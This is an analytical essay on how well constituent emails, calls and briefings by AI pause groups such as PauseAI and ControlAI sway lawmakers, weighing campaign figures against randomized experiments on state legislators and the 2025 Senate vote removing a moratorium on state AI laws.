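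PauseAI US reported having about 30 local groups in 2026 and hoped to have about 75 by the end of the year. At its Washington conference, staff arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least 60 volunteers, some from as far away as Idaho and Alaska. Organizers also shared methods that had worked locally. One had talked to people waiting in line at a music festival, and others immediately made plans to do the same. Another had followed up with a representative's office for weeks until it gave its support.

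An increase from 30 groups to 75 wouldn't show whether the groups last, and some early PauseAI groups elsewhere didn't. A better measure would be how many of the original 30 are still meeting a year later, and how many of those have a leader who didn't found the group.

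## From online messages to political pressure

The last step happens in a lawmaker's office, where supporters can't see what becomes of their messages. A junior staff member might log each one, and the lawmaker could learn from the tally that some voters care about AI risk. The office might then be more willing to meet a campaigner who asks. If enough voters write, the lawmaker could take a public position without looking eccentric.

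PauseAI's leaders care most about the political risk of taking that position. They explain their strategy with an imaginary member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it and does nothing. Acting would mean confronting an industry that her own government is courting, and voters don't write to her about it. In a second version, she has heard from constituents steadily for six months, and the same briefing gives her a position she can defend to her colleagues. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians to fund managers, whose clients forgive them for losing money when the whole market falls but leave if they lose it alone.

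In a real case similar to the story, Saskia Bricmont asked for more public support at PauseAI's Brussels conference. But she was one politician speaking to a friendly audience, and such a request can also be a polite way to put campaigners off. PauseAI could test whether she meant it by getting a few hundred of her voters to write to her and watching what she does next.

### How an office counts its mail

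*Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021), a study based on interviews with 18 senior congressional staff and a survey of 101, reports that many Washington offices screen out messages from people who live outside the district or state. Staff label each message by topic and position, and often add up the totals before a vote or a speech. When Republicans were trying to repeal Barack Obama's healthcare law in 2017, one office sorted its messages into three groups: people who wanted to keep the law, people who thought the repeal didn't go far enough, and people who supported the bill. A letter about superintelligence that took an hour to write may therefore be counted as just one more message about AI.

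On most issues, lawmakers' offices receive very few messages from constituents. Staff then ask organized groups with a stake in a bill for their views, which gives a pause group another way to be heard if the office already knows it. An Australian politician's aide told one PauseAI volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office. The volunteer found this implausible, given how many people tell pollsters they are worried about AI. However, few of those people write to a politician. In an office like that, the lawmaker may learn more from the first few messages than from the next few hundred.

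Lawmakers seem to act on what they learn about voters' opinions. In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson describe a 2008 survey of 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals. They gave a random half of the state's legislators their own districts' results, and those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wanted. Emails are a poorer guide to opinion than a survey, because only people who care strongly write. But a survey could hurt a pause group if it showed that few people in the district cared about superintelligence.

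### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

The best available example of a pause group's messages influencing lawmakers comes from Britain. By 5 May 2026, according to lgonza and a co-author, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's campaign statement. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in devolved legislatures. They credit the 10,000 or more emails from ControlAI's British subscribers with about 5 to 10 of the signatures. That is 4% to 8% of the total, or at least 1,000 to 2,000 emails for each of those signatures.

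The share is higher if only MPs are counted. People use ControlAI's British tool to email MPs, and members of the House of Lords have no constituents. If the 5 to 10 were all MPs, the emails would account for 11% to 22% of the roughly 46 MPs who had signed.

The emails also took little time to send. At one to three minutes each, 1,000 to 2,000 emails take between 17 and 100 hours. ControlAI had about three full-time staff briefing British politicians for 16 months. That is very roughly 7,700 hours, or about 65 hours for each of the remaining signatures. On these figures, an hour of sending emails achieved about as much as an hour of professional lobbying, but this leaves out the staff work and advertising used to build the mailing list.

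About 48.5% of the lawmakers who had not supported the campaign before a briefing went on to sign. If all 160 or so meetings were with different, uncommitted lawmakers, about 78 signatures would have followed a briefing. The other 47 or so lawmakers would have signed without a meeting or before theirs began. Constituents' emails account for only a few of those signatures, so most of these lawmakers presumably responded to ControlAI's own written requests or to colleagues who had already signed.

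All these figures come from people close to the campaign. Both lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded. The two took their data from ControlAI's impact report, website and staff, and gave ControlAI a chance to comment on the draft. They invite criticism, but no independent party appears to have checked which signatures resulted from the emails.

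The larger problem is the lack of a control group. Some MPs who signed after a constituent wrote might have signed anyway, particularly if ControlAI's subscribers cluster in places whose MPs already follow technology. In that case, 5 to 10 is too high. It could also be too low, because an MP who has had a dozen emails about superintelligence may accept a briefing they would otherwise have declined. If that MP then signs, the signature is credited to the briefing, not the emails. The 48.5% is also in doubt, since lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the argument than those who don't.

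ControlAI could settle part of this question with fairly little effort. About 600 MPs had not signed by May. ControlAI could ask its subscribers in a random half of those constituencies to write to their MPs, then request a meeting with all 600. If 20% of MPs normally accept, a test of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. Counting signatures would work less well, because the effect that the assessment estimates would be too small to distinguish from chance, even if the test included every MP.

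Lawmakers who sign the statement also commit to less than ControlAI ultimately wants. The statement mentions the risk of extinction, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, but not for a prohibition or a pause. An MP could sign it and later vote for a law that let development continue under license.

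Two debates in the House of Lords followed ControlAI's campaign. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with the group's help. The amendment would let the government order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. Most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers, while the AI industry focuses on ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

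In Canada, one ControlAI employee briefed about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. ControlAI's published message totals cover only Britain and the United States, so there is no sign that many Canadian emails came first. This supports ControlAI's view that many lawmakers haven't heard the argument. But politicians risk little by holding a hearing, and PauseAI's leaders expect the resistance to come when a government has to restrain a powerful industry.

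### The Big Ask and the Climate Vote

lgonza and the co-author also compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The most encouraging for people who believe in writing to MPs is the Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate change law. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion in support. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in November 2008.

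That is about 485 letter writers for every MP who signed, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 emails for each supporter that ControlAI's subscribers gained. But the comparison overstates the effect of the Big Ask's letters. It credits them with every signature, although Friends of the Earth also had a large coalition and perhaps 10 to 20 staff working on Parliament. The MPs signed an early day motion, which is little more than a list of names. Most of them had also accepted for years that climate change was real, while many of the lawmakers ControlAI briefs have never heard of superintelligence.

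The Big Ask also campaigned for a particular law, so MPs knew what they were supporting and letter writers could tell whether they had won. A pause group could copy this advantage. ControlAI's standard email asks for public support for new laws in general, and Sobel's amendment would have been a more concrete subject.

Greenpeace's Climate Vote campaign is less encouraging. In about a year, starting in 2023, it trained 2,500 volunteers, knocked on 50,000 doors and collected 223,737 pledges from voters. Its supporters sent parliamentary candidates 10,315 emails, about one for every 22 pledges. ControlAI's British subscribers sent almost the same number of emails, although ControlAI had 15 or fewer staff and Greenpeace had at least 300.

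lgonza and the co-author conclude that it is difficult to turn broad public support into commitments from politicians, and that briefing lawmakers directly avoids the difficulty. This is a little unfair to Greenpeace, which was collecting pledges from voters, and a candidate may worry about thousands of pledges in a constituency without receiving a single email. The eight campaigns were also all well known and relatively successful. They show how ControlAI compares with other campaigns that did well, but say nothing about how many campaigns generated 10,000 emails and got nowhere.

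### Experiments on state legislators

Testing whether messages change votes requires choosing at random which lawmakers receive them. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University did this in a New Hampshire experiment published in 2009. According to Magee's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2020), Bergan worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. He randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's software directed supporters' emails to only one of them. Legislators in the group that received emails were more likely to support the policy in two pivotal votes.

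*Writing Your Representatives*, which reviews the evidence on messaging campaigns, reports a difference of 20 percentage points between the groups, from an average of only three emails per legislator. Most of those emails were probably form letters, though Bergan's paper doesn't specify. The result is striking, but with 60 legislators in each group, the margin of error could be as much as 18 points either way, so the true effect might have been tiny or nearly twice as large.

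Bergan suggested in his conclusion, reproduced in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), that phone calls might work better because they are more personal. He and Richard Cole then tested calls during a 2011 campaign for an anti-bullying law in Michigan. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes how a consulting firm phoned constituents, told them about the bill and connected those who were willing directly to their legislator's office. The 148 legislators were each due to get 22, 33, 65 or no calls.

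Legislators in the groups assigned to get calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, and 65 calls had no more effect than 22. Emails in New Hampshire had a larger estimated effect, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that emails work better.

This was a follow-up by the same researcher with a different medium, state and bill, so it wasn't an independent replication. The closest thing to one is a 2020 experiment by Yan, summarized in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023). A call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

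The gap between these experiments and ControlAI's estimate is very large:

| Campaign | Messages per lawmaker | Estimated gain in support | Messages per extra supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire emails | 3 | 20 points | 15 |
| Michigan phone calls (smallest group) | 22 | 12 points | About 180 |
| ControlAI's emails to British MPs | About 15 | 0.8 to 1.5 points | 1,000 to 2,000 |

District size is part of the explanation. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails represent one constituent in a thousand. A British MP represents more than 100,000 people and would need over 100 emails to hear from the same share. The American legislators also had to vote, whereas an MP can ignore ControlAI's statement. Bergan himself expects smaller effects on prominent and polarizing issues. Few voters had strong feelings about Michigan's bullying bill, and presumably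 few lobbyists worked against it.

*Writing Your Representatives* extrapolates from the experiments to estimate that changing the outcome of one vote in Congress would take about 2.2 million messages, with a plausible range from 810,000 to 17 million. The estimate assumes a smaller effect than Bergan found, accounts for how often a small shift in votes would reverse a result, and adjusts for the country's larger population and the greater attention that Congress gets. If ControlAI's 195,000 messages had all been about a single vote, they would have had roughly a 10% chance of changing its outcome (range 1% to 24%). They were about superintelligence in general, so the real chance that they have changed the outcome of any particular vote is probably much lower.

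Experimental evidence is weaker for briefings than for messages. Camp and colleagues ran four experiments in which lobbyists gave policy information to randomly chosen state legislators, and found no effect in any of them. In one, a disabled veteran met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. They co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills he was supposed to discuss with them, compared with 16.3% without a briefing. When a member of the legislature's own staff presented the same information, the figure was 26.7%, though the difference shrank to about 4 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for which bills each person covered.

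Legislators seem wary of information from people who want something, which raises some doubt about how much ControlAI's briefings persuade lawmakers rather than find ones who were already ready to sign. But a first briefing on superintelligence may contain much more that is new to them than one on a familiar subject like a veterans' bill. If wariness is the obstacle, emails from constituents could help by showing an office that ControlAI isn't the only one asking.

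### What congressional staff say

Congressional staff generally take visits and individualized emails seriously, but are much more skeptical of form letters. In a 2017 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that studies how Congress works, 94% said that visits from constituents would have some or a lot of influence on an undecided lawmaker, and 92% said the same of individualized emails. In an older survey by the foundation, *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*, half of staff believed that groups send identical messages without the constituent's knowledge or consent, and another quarter weren't sure.

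Congressional staff sometimes have reason to discount form emails. A chief of staff interviewed for *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* recalled replying to a constituent who insisted they had never contacted the office, apparently having forgotten signing a form email. The House of Representatives also receives mass mailings from campaign groups through a separate channel, which may make them easier to disregard.

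People may say in a survey that they listen to voters because it sounds good, so a small experiment within the same study is more useful. The researchers asked senior staff to imagine that their office had received 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill, with either similar or different wording. Staff rated the letters on four-point scales. Going from 2 letters to 20 raised the letters' significance for staff's advice by 0.55 points. Going from 20 to 200 added only 0.15, which could easily be chance. Similar wording lowered the rating by 0.46 points, nearly as much as going from 2 letters to 20 raised it.

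Staff seemed somewhat more likely to mention the letters to the lawmaker when there were 200 rather than 20, though the evidence for this was weaker. Volume may therefore help an issue get noticed even when it doesn't change the advice staff give. The letters were hypothetical, and fewer than one in ten of the staff contacted took part in the survey.

All this fits the Michigan result, where 22 calls had as much effect as 65. The early messages seem to matter most, at least on issues that an office rarely hears about. If that holds for AI, a pause group's national total matters less than how many offices have heard from at least 20 of their own voters in their own words. ControlAI's British emails average 15 per MP, but some MPs have probably had 50 and others none. One supporter in a constituency that has sent no emails may help more than several in one that has sent dozens.

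PauseAI's leaders would put more weight on numbers. They argue that briefers make the case and letters only need to show that voters care, so clumsy prose does no harm. They also say that politicians judge a movement partly by its commitment. Identical emails show that many people support a cause but not that they are very committed to it, which may be why staff discount them.

### The fight over state AI laws

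The largest recent test of online pressure on AI policy took place in the United States in 2025. House Republicans had added a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI to a tax and spending bill. Leaders in both chambers and the White House initially backed the ban. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* attributes the amendment to Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Marsha Blackburn.

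Many groups campaigned online against the ban, and pause groups were a small part of the effort. PauseAI US asked its newsletter readers to act. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, emailed supporters asking for five-minute calls and said it needed "phones ringing off the hook". An appeal to people in AI safety gave them a script and urged them to phone their senators every day, arguing that the ban broke a Senate rule against putting non-budget measures in a budget bill. One reader who followed the issue replied that the ban's supporters already knew about the rule, and that callers would do better to explain what was wrong with the ban.

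Demand Progress (2025), which led a coalition of more than 140 groups, said its campaigns had driven more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about "reckless AI policies", which could include messages about other AI issues. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* gives a separate total for a campaign with several partners. Adding the two figures would probably count some people twice.

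If all 100,000 people had written once to both of their senators, each senator would have received 2,000 messages on average. *Writing Your Representatives* suggests that a member of Congress now gets perhaps 3,000 contacts a week, though its author couldn't find a primary source for this. The drive would then have added less than a normal week's contacts over several weeks, enough for an office to notice but not enough to overwhelm it.

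Averages also don't show which offices mattered. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the ban, four Republicans were enough to remove it. A few hundred calls to an undecided Republican could have had more effect than 50,000 to senators who had already decided. None of the published totals show which offices received the messages.

Senators also heard from people with far more influence than individual callers. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists opposition to the moratorium from legislators in all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes a "relentless campaign" by conservative politicians, think tanks and social groups that wore down support for it. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, a longer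 extract from the AP story, includes the view that Republican hostility to big technology companies was decisive.

Blackburn agreed with Senator Ted Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some state laws, including ones to protect children online, but the deal collapsed within about a day. Blackburn said its wording was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection, and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban altogether.

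Several campaigns took credit for the Senate's removal of the ban. The conservative activist Mike Davis had gone on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators. The Dallas Express quoted him as saying that Google and Meta had the ban "in the bag" until his organization and Bannon's program "sprang into action". Action Network's *Stop Congress from deregulating AI*, a page for contacting Congress about a later attempt, says that "Americans spoke up" and the Senate removed the ban. Davis has a slightly better case than most, because Republican senators worry about voters like Bannon's viewers. But the calls, the governors' opposition and the collapse of the deal all came close together, and any of them could explain the result.

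Once the ban was certain to fail, senators who had supported it had little reason to defend it, so the final count of 99 votes against it is almost no evidence of how many changed their minds or why. Suppose that the governors, conservative activists and online callers had each turned four different Republicans against the ban. It would still have failed if any one of these groups had done nothing, but it would have survived if all three had. In that case, the callers would deserve some of the credit for defeating the ban, but not all of it.

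Demand Progress could have tested the effect of the calls by asking supporters in a random half of states to phone a week earlier, then comparing what senators from the two halves said about the ban during that week. But few organizers would agree to keep half of their supporters waiting in the middle of an urgent campaign. Collecting records of calls to individual offices and interviewing staff soon after the vote would have been more realistic.

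Defeating the ban was also easier than winning a pause would be. Opponents of the ban wanted to keep laws that states had already passed, and they had allies in both parties with very different reasons for objecting. A pause group needs Congress to pass a new law that companies will fight, and then needs other countries to agree. After the vote, supporters of a ban tried to put similar language into a defense spending bill, which is why Action Network was asking people to write again.

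A later petition drive improved on this by gathering more support in the districts of influential politicians. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition petition urges Democratic AI Commission to oppose preemption* reports more than 25,000 petitions asking a Democratic commission on AI to oppose limits on state laws. Over 3,000 came from the districts of the commission's three co-chairs, an average of about 1,000 per district, compared with roughly 50 in the others. The organizers can therefore tell the co-chairs, who have direct influence over the party's position, that their own voters care. That is much more useful to the organizers than another 3,000 names from around the country.

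### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill comes far closer to the pause groups' demands than the defense of state laws did, but it is unclear whether online campaigns helped bring it about. ControlAI's supporters had sent most or all of their 195,000 messages to American officials by June, before the bill was introduced. But AI researchers had also been giving public warnings for three years, and lawmakers could have acted on those alone. The Resistbot letter asking Congress to support the bill doesn't help settle the question, because its 135 signers were responding to a bill that already had sponsors.

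It takes very little outside pressure to get a bill introduced, since a single member can do it. Co-sponsorship would be more informative. ControlAI's tools match people to their lawmakers, so the group should be able to check whether members who had received more messages by September were more likely to co-sponsor the bill. It would need to account for party and any briefings it had given members. Even then, a link could exist because districts with many worried voters tend to elect members who share their worries. The sponsors and their staff could say more directly what prompted them, and whether constituents' messages played a part.
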